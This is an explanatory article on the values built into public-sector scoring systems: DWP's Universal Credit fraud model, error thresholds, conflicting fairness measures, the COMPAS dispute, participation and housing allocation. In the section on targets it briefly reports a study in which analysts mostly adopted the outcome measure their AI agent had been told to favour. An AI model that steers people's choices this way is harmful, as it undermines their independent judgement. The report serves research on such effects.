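# Whose Values an AI Decision System Should Encode in Public Services, and How Affected People Have Been Involved

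## Public decision systems and the idea of participation

A public decision system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people so that an official, or the software itself, can make decisions such as whether to pay a benefit now or check the claim first, which family a social worker should visit, or who gets the next available flat. Many of these systems are statistical models that learn patterns from past cases. Others are plain rules that programmers wrote by hand, which can do as much harm as a model. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. Everyone can read the rule and it does not mention sex, yet it may exclude women on maternity leave.

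When a public service uses decision software, the people who choose its rules, data and cut-offs make part of each decision in advance, taking over much of the discretion an official would otherwise use. Some of those choices are moral ones. The people the system sorts (the affected people) have seldom helped make them, and researchers, campaigners and a few public bodies have been trying to change that.

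### One request, from application to decision

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they later repay. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to require every applicant to attend an appointment first. According to Trendall (2026) in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, auditors reported in 2020 about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims from the first year and a half of online applications, and the department brought in new controls, including a machine-learning model.

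When someone requests a Universal Credit advance, the system immediately sends the details of the claim to a model that estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that if the probability is above a threshold, the request goes to DWP staff for review. An employee then reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the employee does not see the score and is not told that a model selected the case. The department also includes requests from a control group, so that a referral alone does not suggest fraud. An applicant who is refused can appeal or make another request.

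The harm to an honest applicant is delay. DWP's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the median advance went out the same day if no fraud control stopped it, and a day later if the model flagged it and an employee then approved it. That harm is mild by the standards of this field, but these applicants asked for money because they could not wait for it, and the median does not show how long the slowest cases took.

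Scholars of public administration often classify systems by whether the model advises an official or decides alone. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a version with three categories, in which a system suggests a judgement to a human, takes over part of the judging, or replaces the human. DWP says its model makes no automated decisions, which is true of refusals. But according to the transparency record, there are also requests that are "approved automatically", so officials never see most of the requests below the threshold.

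When the model for advances misses a case, the applicant is hardly affected, because they have the money. A miss matters much more when a flag brings help instead of suspicion, because the person missed is the one who suffers. Another DWP model, described in the department's *Urgent Journal Messages*, scans what claimants write to their case managers and predicts which messages may point to a risk of harm, so that staff can answer those first. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports a volume of two million messages a month.

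### One hundred applicants

Suppose that 100 people ask for an advance, 10 of the requests are fraudulent, and the model flags 20 people. The *base rate*, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs, is 10%.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a check | 6 | 14 (false positives) | 20 |
| Paid without a check | 4 (false negatives) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

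A *false positive* is a person the model wrongly flags, and a *false negative* is one it should have flagged but didn't. The *threshold* is the score above which the model flags someone, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. If the department lowers the threshold until the model flags 40 people, including 9 of the 10 fraudsters, it catches three more fraudsters but delays 17 more honest applicants. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to lose an advance to a fraudster compared with keeping an honest person waiting, and more data will not settle that.

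DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent advances than a random sample, but that ratio means little without the base rate. The model in the table's invented example does about equally well (6 in 20 is three times the base rate of 10%), and 14 of the 20 people it flags are honest. With a base rate of 1%, 97 of every 100 people flagged by a model three times better than chance would be honest. The base rate for advances is uncertain, as the department's own estimate of fraud and error ranges from zero to £60 million a year.

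The *target*, probably the most important term here, is the recorded outcome that a system is built to predict. It can differ from the outcome people care about. The column headed "Fraudulent" is possible only in an invented example, because a real department has only its records. For the advances model, a referral counts as correct when an employee refused the payment. If employees sometimes refuse honest people, those refusals are recorded as successes, and a model trained on them will learn to refer similar people.

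Even a base rate depends on such definitions. DWP also runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff recheck existing Universal Credit claims they think may be wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found a mistake in 20% of the claims they checked in 2024–25. A random sample of claims turned up mistakes in 24%, so targeting appeared to do worse than random selection. The department replied that the two figures are hard to compare because the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger sums. This explanation is reasonable, and by giving it the department concedes that somebody has to decide what counts as an "incorrect claim".

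Errors also fall unevenly. DWP found that the advances model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while employees refused about the same share of the referrals in both groups. It follows that an honest foreign applicant ran something like twice the risk of a needless check. Applicants aged 55 to 65 came off worse: the model referred them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The department undertook to retrain the model and judged it reasonable to keep using it meanwhile. Race, disability and sex it could not examine, because too few of the people whom the model flagged had answered the equality questions. (A formula that lays down which of these quantities should be equal across groups is a *fairness measure*.)

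### Why somebody's values have to go in

Legislation requires DWP to pay people their benefits on time and in full, but someone still has to choose which errors to target. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, puts fraud in 2025–26 at £6.8 billion and overpayments from claimants' honest mistakes at £2.0 billion. It also reports that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion they were eligible for because of their own errors. A model could be designed to look for any of these, and the advances model looks for fraud.

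The auditor does not regard the £3.7 billion shortfall as irregular spending, because claimants are not legally entitled to the higher amount until they report the change or send the evidence. That is a good reason to keep it out of the fraud statistics, but it does little to justify not looking for it, and a department that cared most about poverty might well look for it first.

Even the labels in the records reflect judgments about who is to blame for an overpayment. Claimants sometimes fail to declare income from another benefit that DWP pays. In some of these cases, the department records the overpayment as the claimant's error, although its own files show the other benefit. The National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018–19 and would classify these overpayments as official error. They came to only £62 million in 2025–26, but a model trained on those labels would reproduce the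 department's judgment, and its scores would not show that the judgment was disputed.

LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* presents Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's study of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and determine who is eligible for social support. Officials collect administrative data, which the system uses to sort households into classes. Cordella and Gualdi argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it regards as deserving, as well as deliver an existing policy faster. When a law gives priority to the most vulnerable, someone still has to decide whether that means the people in the worst state now or the people for whom help would make the most difference, and these groups can be very different.

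That somebody is usually a team inside the agency. For the advances model it is DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, and outsiders can check little of its work. Trendall counted 17 fields in the transparency record where the department had withheld details because, it said, fraudsters could use them. This is a fair worry for a fraud model, but withholding the details also prevents claimants from finding out which facts about them raise the score and arguing about whether those facts should.

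The returns are also modest. Trendall quotes the department telling Parliament that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The department alone decided whether those savings justified the checks on everyone else the model flagged, which is again a question of values.

### A live test in late 2026

Far more people may soon come under a similar model. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reported that the department is testing one that picks claims for Targeted Case Review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The model is quite possibly one of the four that the National Audit Office listed as in development a year earlier, since the Office described one of them as a tool to detect and correct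 fraud and error in Universal Credit claims.

The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may show that DWP is paying a claimant too little. But the programme's main measure of success is money saved. It had saved £581 million by March 2025, from 1.15 million reviews, and is expected to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. A model used in the programme will probably have the same measure of success unless somebody chooses another.

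Four weeks before the newspaper report, the government had answered a question from the Conservative MP Ben Spencer. He had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (the traits, such as age and race, that British equality law covers). The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of these figures and states that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test because a case review is formally an accuracy check, not a fraud investigation, though a claimant who gets the letter may not feel the difference.

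### Where the idea of participation comes from

In this field, *participation* means any arrangement through which people outside the development team can influence decisions about a system. The idea predates AI in government. It grew out of Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where researchers such as the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with trade unions on the computer systems that employers were introducing. The researchers wanted to shift power over technology towards the workers it affected. The name *participatory design* became common only later, largely as North American researchers adopted the approach.

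Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, single out one of these projects, UTOPIA, which produced a legal agreement backed by union authority. On their reading, the union made participation effective because its power did not depend on the employer's goodwill. They are critics who want to restore the political version of participatory design, and they point out that Latin America had its own tradition, participatory action research, which the usual Scandinavian history omits. People who apply for an emergency advance lack the print workers' power to strike, and few of them belong to any body that could bargain for them, so any influence they have over a decision system usually comes from the agency that runs it.

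The other standard reference is a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US federal government on participation in its urban programmes. Urban renewal and the civil rights movement had by then made "participation" a term that was widely approved of but rarely defined. On the two lowest rungs, *manipulation* and *therapy*, officials use meetings to engineer support or correct participants' attitudes, which Arnstein did not count as participation. She called the next three rungs, *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, tokenism. People on these rungs may hear and speak, and under placation a few get seats on a committee, but officials remain free to ignore them. Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs, where they negotiate with officials as *partners*, hold *delegated power* over a particular decision, or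 have full *citizen control*.

On the ladder, publishing a transparency record for the advances model is informing. Asking claimants' groups to comment on the fairness assessment would be consultation, and giving two claimants seats on an internal board that can outvote them would be placation. If a committee with a claimant majority set the threshold, and the department had to use it, that would be delegated power.

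Pandey and Saxena argue that researchers in human-computer interaction turned the ladder into a rubric for grading projects and lost Arnstein's argument about authority. The ladder is also limited because it measures only how much power participants have, not who should have it. A claimants' committee with full control could still set a threshold badly, or set one that other stakeholders, such as the taxpayers who fund the benefit or the staff who carry out the checks, would have good reason to reject.

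Anyone who builds or judges a decision system first has to identify the moral choices inside it, since people cannot take part in a choice they cannot see. The next step is to establish which competing standards could settle those choices and who has the authority to pick among them. Only then does it make sense to ask which people to involve, at what stage, with how much influence and by what method. Methods include workshops and interviews, a standing advisory board, surveys that turn people's judgements into a numerical rule, and public hearings and citizens' juries. Some participants will want no system at all, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and an agency has to know beforehand whether it would accept that answer. The last step is to check whether any of this changed the system.

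## Finding the moral choices inside a scoring system

The moral choices in a scoring system mostly look like technical settings. A developer picks an outcome to predict, assembles past cases, sets a cut-off and runs some tests. Each step usually leaves a trace in the project's documents. The table lists these traces in the order a developer faces the choices.

| Choice | What somebody has to value | Where to look |
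|---|---|---|
| Target | Which outcome matters enough to act on | The definition of the "label", "outcome" or "correct referral" |
| Data and variables | Whose past judgments to learn from, and which facts may count against a person | The source and dates of the training data; the list of variables |
| Weights on errors | How bad a needless flag is compared with a missed case | A table of costs, if one exists; otherwise any reweighting of the training data |
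| Threshold | How sure to be before acting | The cut-off score, and the number of cases staff can handle |
| Fairness measure | Which inequality between groups to prevent | The bias test or equality assessment |
| What happens to a flagged person | Whether a flag is a burden or a help, and how large | Staff guidance, more often than the model's own documentation |

### The target

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts only have records of the people police catch, not of everyone who commits a crime, so reoffending has to be measured by some recorded event. ProPublica tested the score in 2016, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* has a section on this definition. The developer, Northpointe, had used fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge. ProPublica interpreted this as a new offence that ended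 in a jail booking, usually within two years, and excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that black and white Americans who commit the same offence face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that predicts any arrest can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants pose. A developer can instead predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased, but these are much rarer, so predicting them produces more false alarms. In ProPublica's samples, about 46% of defendants had some new arrest and 16% had one for violence, and only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violence came true.

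Other targets are convenient substitutes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients with the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Testing the algorithm's accuracy against spending records would not have revealed this, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

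They examine a subtler fault, in which a model predicts the wrong outcome. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, built its screening tool for staff who answer a child-protection hotline. These staff need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. But the records mix children whose cases staff closed with children whose families received visits and services. If the services worked, the second group's recorded outcomes look good, and a model trained on them will rate such children as low risk. In symbols, let X be the known facts, Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without intervention. The staff need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention, but an ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under past staff decisions.

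One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff closed. This works if the recorded facts include everything relevant that influenced the staff, and if staff closed at least some cases of every kind. Neither condition can be safely assumed. A screener, for example, may hear things on the phone that the database doesn't record.

Developers increasingly use AI for this kind of work. Zhang and Coston had 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic write risk models for child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the prompt gave no hint of the problem, the five newest models dealt with it in 23% of their child-welfare programs and 2% of their healthcare programs, and the six earlier models never did in either setting. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, the newest models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption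 and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the programs were correct. So the models can do the statistics if somebody has already decided what to predict, but that person may not be paying attention. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

### Data and variables

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on the city's own past investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the city's documents are unusually open about this. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. A model trained on such labels, like one trained on DWP's records of refused advances, reproduces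 the staff's judgments.

None of the model's 15 variables referred explicitly to gender or ethnic background. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is a mistake to treat such an omission as the mark of a fair system, as many people do. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treats men and women with the same score alike will therefore be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court has accepted the practice. Northpointe also sells a version of COMPAS for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

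Leaving out ordinary facts can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores could be accurate on average for every racial group, and the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy people because of where they live. It is therefore worth checking which variables a scoring system leaves out.

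Sometimes there is no public list of a score's inputs. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but Northpointe objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them are not predictors in the risk score. The formula is a trade secret, and outsiders disagree about whether it includes sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the Broward County score as gender-neutral, while the philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, includes sex among the likely inputs.

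### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose that a model puts the probability that a case needs investigating at p. Investigating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cost(FP), where FP stands for a false positive. Leaving the case alone is a mistake with probability p and has an expected cost of p × cost(FN), where FN stands for a false negative. Investigating is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

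p > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN)).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold for investigating is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. At that probability, five similar cases contain on average one real case and four that would be investigated needlessly, so investigating all five does as much harm as investigating none. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the derivation, which goes back to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Elkan notes that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

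Standard software sets the cutoff at 0.5, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. A developer who never considers how bad each error is still builds that judgment into the system. Preparing the data can also change how the errors are weighted. Ling and Sheng show that doubling the proportion of positive cases has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing one, so a line about "balancing the dataset" in a technical report may contain the most important moral judgment in the project.

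The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless flag. Taken at face value, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 means that the city considered a missed case about four-fifths as bad as a needless investigation. But the formula only works with true probabilities, so a published threshold is hard to interpret without the base rate behind it. Amsterdam's scores came from training data in which about half the cases were positive. If 7% of real applications had deserved investigation and nothing else had differed, Elkan's correction for a change in base rate would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. The same cut-off would then imply that a missed case was ten times as bad as a needless investigation.

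People also disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal justice that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those ratios correspond to detention thresholds of 28% and about 6%. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending would be released under the first threshold and jailed under the second, even though the model's prediction is the same.

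Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The simple formula measures each error against the correct decision for the same person, which can obscure the harm that correct decisions do. Corbett-Davies and Goel count the harm of detention for everyone a judge detains, including those who would have reoffended. The threshold then becomes the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If that benefit is twice the harm, a judge should detain only people with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime.

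Long points out that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights as well as making that person worse off, and that moral philosophers have no agreed way of weighing a risk of violating rights against a risk of harm. Long also accepts, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel, that if detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, this could justify a higher threshold for them. Agencies often set the threshold according to how many cases their staff can handle. This is a sensible way to run an office, but it makes the weight given to a missed case depend on the budget.

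### Why fairness measures conflict

The next choice is which quantity should be equal across groups. One option is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. If PPV is equal, a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. Another is the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. If FPR is equal, people without the outcome are equally likely to be flagged in every group. Both seem like properties a fair system should have, but in most real populations a system cannot equalize PPV and FPR at the same time.

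The reason is arithmetic. Take a group in which a share p has the outcome, and let TPR, the *true positive rate*, be the share of those people whom the model flags. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that ratio gives the wrong flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

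FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The two invented groups below both have a PPV of 50% and a TPR of 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
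| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Without the outcome | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 8.9% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The agency could raise the share of innocent people flagged in group B to 20%, matching group A, by flagging another 100 innocent people there. This would find no more real cases, and only 31% of the flags in group B would then be correct. The agency could instead flag fewer people in group A, but it would probably miss more of the real cases there. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances has the same pattern between UK and foreign nationals.

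Chouldechova published this identity, with 1 − FNR in place of the TPR. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three requirements for scores that express probabilities. The first is *calibration* within each group, which means that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who do not have it.

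All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. With equal base rates, p/(1 − p) is the same for both groups, which allows all three to hold but does not guarantee it. With perfect prediction, nobody is wrongly flagged, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups. A score can almost satisfy all three conditions only if the groups or predictions almost fit one of these exceptions. The theorem also covers human judges and caseworkers, so scrapping the software would not remove the conflict.

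*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to American debates about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves more broadly that, as long as the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests of this type and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because few people would want every conceivable difference between groups to vanish, but it weakens any defence of a system based on the number of fairness tests it has passed. Approximate fairness remains possible, and the paper calculates how much it reduces predictive power.

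### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica counted everyone above "low" as higher risk. It justified this cut-off by citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

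| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk label, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than black reoffenders to have a low-risk one. Northpointe analysed the same data in its *Response to ProPublica* and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion, citing the third row, where a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers found the scores roughly calibrated by race.

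Both sides had calculated correctly. The rate of new arrests was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white ones, so a label that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates. By the identity, if the white defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as the black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the black defendants' 45%. Some critics said that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off they preferred.

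*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that an error in constructing ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the error rates ProPublica stressed, and it does not settle which of the two measures should matter more.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain that ProPublica's measure is appealing because people who do not go on to reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than similar people in another group. Long replies that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and gives the example of a teacher whose B grades are right 80% of the time in both sections of a course. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B; the second has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to two of the 20 A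 papers in the first section (10%) and to four of the 10 in the second (40%). Long's point is that the teacher made errors but was no harsher on the second section, because a B had the same 20% chance of being wrong in both. Equalising the rates would mean holding the sections to different standards, just as equal false positive rates for defendants would mean jailing some white defendants at a level of risk at which black defendants go free.

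This is a strong argument, but it depends on each paper having a true grade. A new arrest is a much worse guide to whether someone reoffended, and Long does not claim that COMPAS is fair. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses causal methods to argue that the COMPAS data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make it worse. It also argues that fairness constraints can improve decisions, which would weaken the usual assumption that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. If part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, then equal reliability in predicting arrests is a weaker defence than Northpointe claimed.

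Better facts can therefore change how much each number should be trusted, but they cannot settle whether a court owes defendants equally reliable labels or an equal risk of error. Nobody had asked the people of Broward County about that choice. Amsterdam chose another measure, the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged.

### What happens to a flagged person

How much these errors matter depends on what the agency does with the flag. Chouldechova considers a simple case where defendants above the cut-off receive a long sentence and the rest a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With the Broward error rates and hypothetical sentences of one and three years, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about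 five months longer on average than white ones. If a high score led only to an extra phone call from a probation officer, the same error rates would matter little.

Being flagged as high-risk can also bring help. American federal courts, for example, use another risk score to support efforts to reduce reoffending. So a fairness measure that protects a group from punishment can also keep its members from getting a benefit. Long imagines using COMPAS to give cash to high-risk defendants. Equal false positive rates would then require a *higher* threshold for black defendants, who would find it harder to get the money.

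When help is scarce, someone also has to decide how scores determine who gets it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the neediest category before moving to the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share of the available help. Suppose 100 households urgently need a flat, 300 need one less urgently, and the weights give the urgent group 40% of the flats.

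| Chance of a flat (urgent / less urgent) | 200 flats | 100 flats |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% / 33% | 100% / 0% |
| Weighted shares | 80% / 40% | 40% / 20% |

If the supply of flats is halved, urgent households are still twice as likely as the others to get one under weighted shares, but under strict ranking they go from being three times as likely to being the only households that get one. Moon and Guha show that strict ranking can also create very large gaps between, for example, racial groups, if one group has more of its members in the lower category. This can happen even when everyone within a category has the same chance. An agency that tested its score for bias when flats were plentiful could therefore find a much larger gap after a budget cut, even if nobody had changed the model.

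## The moral standards that compete in welfare, sentencing and schooling

Strict ranking and weighted shares both depend on a decision about who should come first. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, follows the political theorist Jon Elster in treating this as a question of *local justice*. Hospitals, draft boards and schools each work out their own rule for rationing a good or sharing a burden, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for the others. Whoever programs a decision system has to write down how it combines such rules, which an official deciding case by case can leave unstated.

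### Who should get the flat

Das describes three rules that depend on how well off people are. An agency can help those who are worst off now (greatest need), those who would be best off afterwards (best result), or those whose lives the help would improve most (greatest gain). It can also choose by waiting time, by what people deserve, or by what saves public money. In this invented example, one flat is available, and "serious harm" means a death or a long hospital stay within a year.

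| Applicant | Risk of serious harm without the flat | Risk with the flat | Reduction in points | Months waiting | Saving to public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 5 | $4,000 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30 | 8 | $9,000 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10 | 30 | $1,000 |
| D | 40% | 25% | 15 | 12 | $40,000 |

The agency would give the flat to A if it prioritised need, and to B if it prioritised gain, because housing lowers B's risk by 30 points and A's by only 10. It would choose C if it prioritised either how well off the person would be afterwards or how long they had waited, and D if it prioritised saving money. Even if every number in the table were right, the agency would still have to decide which of these standards to use.

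A hundred flats for people like A would prevent 10 cases of serious harm, and a hundred for people like B would prevent 30. Putting need first therefore means one more person seriously harmed for every five flats, which is hard to defend if the only aim is to prevent harm. For this reason, battlefield medics and hospitals short of ventilators prioritise patients by how much treatment would help them, and pass over those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save.

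Yet most American homelessness services put the neediest first, and so do waiting lists for organs from dead donors, even where transplanting healthier patients earlier might save more years of life overall. Das's explanation is that people find it damaging to live in a society that could abandon them when they are at their worst. It also matters why A gains so little. If A has a severe mental illness and the flat comes without a nurse, the gain is small partly because the nurse is missing. An agency that ranks by gain will keep passing over people like A when it could be paying for the nurse.

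Gain is also harder to estimate than need. Need is E[Y(0) | X], the expected harm without help, which Allegheny County's hotline staff also had to know. Gain is E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with help. No person's records contain both outcomes, and an agency that has seldom housed a certain kind of person has little evidence of what housing does for them. Need has a different weakness, because agencies often measure it by asking people. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the Los Angeles policymakers interviewed thought vulnerability scores were inflated, since clients and caseworkers know that a high score can lead to a flat.

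Ranking people by waiting time requires no prediction. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reports that homeless services in the United States and Canada often worked on a first-come, first-served basis before governments required coordinated assessment. Applicants can check whether such a rule was followed, and nobody has to question them about the worst things that have happened to them. But the rule favors people who heard about the list first, and it places someone in immediate danger behind everyone already waiting. Some places combine waiting time with need. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) uses data from a large US county that sorts people into queues by their predicted risk of homelessness and then serves each queue in order of arrival. Only waiting time counts within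 a queue, so the county's choice of where to divide the queues matters a great deal.

The usual warning against allocating help by desert, meaning what people are thought to deserve, is the Seattle committee that chose which patients would get dialysis in the 1960s. Das quotes a later verdict that the committee relied heavily on "criteria of social worth", which favoured the better off. Desert is still used in less offensive ways. For example, some supportive flats in Los Angeles are open only to veterans because of who funds them, and many people would say that veterans have earned this priority.

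DWP's model for advances protects public money by looking for fraud. A housing system can protect it by giving priority to homeless people whose future use of public services will probably cost the most, as does a model by Toros and Flaming that Johnston and colleagues describe. The savings could then pay for helping others. This is a respectable argument, but such a system would put D, who is often in hospital, ahead of A, who never goes to hospital but may be in more danger.

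Elster's list also includes power and influence, which no agency would program into a decision system. One of the Los Angeles policymakers said that staff have to act when a politician calls about a particular client, whatever the client's score.

### Equal access or equal results

A rule for ranking individuals does not settle what an agency owes to groups. *Allocation parity* means that people in every racial group receive housing at the same rate, and *outcome parity* means that they escape homelessness at the same rate. The difference matters in Los Angeles, where a committee of the city's homelessness authority found in 2018 that black clients received permanent supportive housing (a flat with services such as case management) at least as often as other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. Housing was also scarce there in 2024, when about 75,000 people were homeless and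 most of the system's 22,266 units of permanent housing were already occupied.

A small example with two groups of 100 people and 80 flats shows why the two parities conflict. In group X, 30% of people escape homelessness without a flat and 80% with one. In group Y, which faces more obstacles, the figures are 20% and 70%.

| | Flats for X / Y | People who escape homelessness in X / Y |
|---|---|---|
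| Equal access | 40 / 40 | 50 / 40 |
| Equal results | 30 / 50 | 45 / 45 |

Ninety people escape homelessness either way, so efficiency doesn't favor either option. To achieve equal results for both groups, the agency has to give Y more flats. It could equalize both flats and results only if the groups' different circumstances happened to cancel out. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) examines such conflicts at different stages of the Los Angeles process, from assessment to what happens after someone moves in.

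Johnston and colleagues asked 13 people who directly influence how Los Angeles ranks its homeless residents about the choice between competing moral standards. Ten had advisory roles and three represented leading service providers. Two of the 13 had been homeless. The interviewer showed them results from a model trained on the city's records. It assigns each client to a queue for supportive housing, short-term help with rent, or services only, and aims to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness. One version equalised access to supportive housing across racial groups, and another equalised the rate at which each group left homelessness. In simulation, either version would have got about 300 more people out of homelessness than the historical policy if staff had followed every recommendation.

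Several of the policymakers liked the gains in equity but disagreed on which version was better. One felt more comfortable with equal access, reasoning that the model learns what works from past cases, so if agencies had mostly helped white and black clients, Latino and Asian clients might "get the short end of the stick". Another objected to the equal-access version because "not every person needs permanent supportive housing". Better records could in principle resolve the worry about past cases, but not the objection that equal shares are the wrong aim when needs differ.

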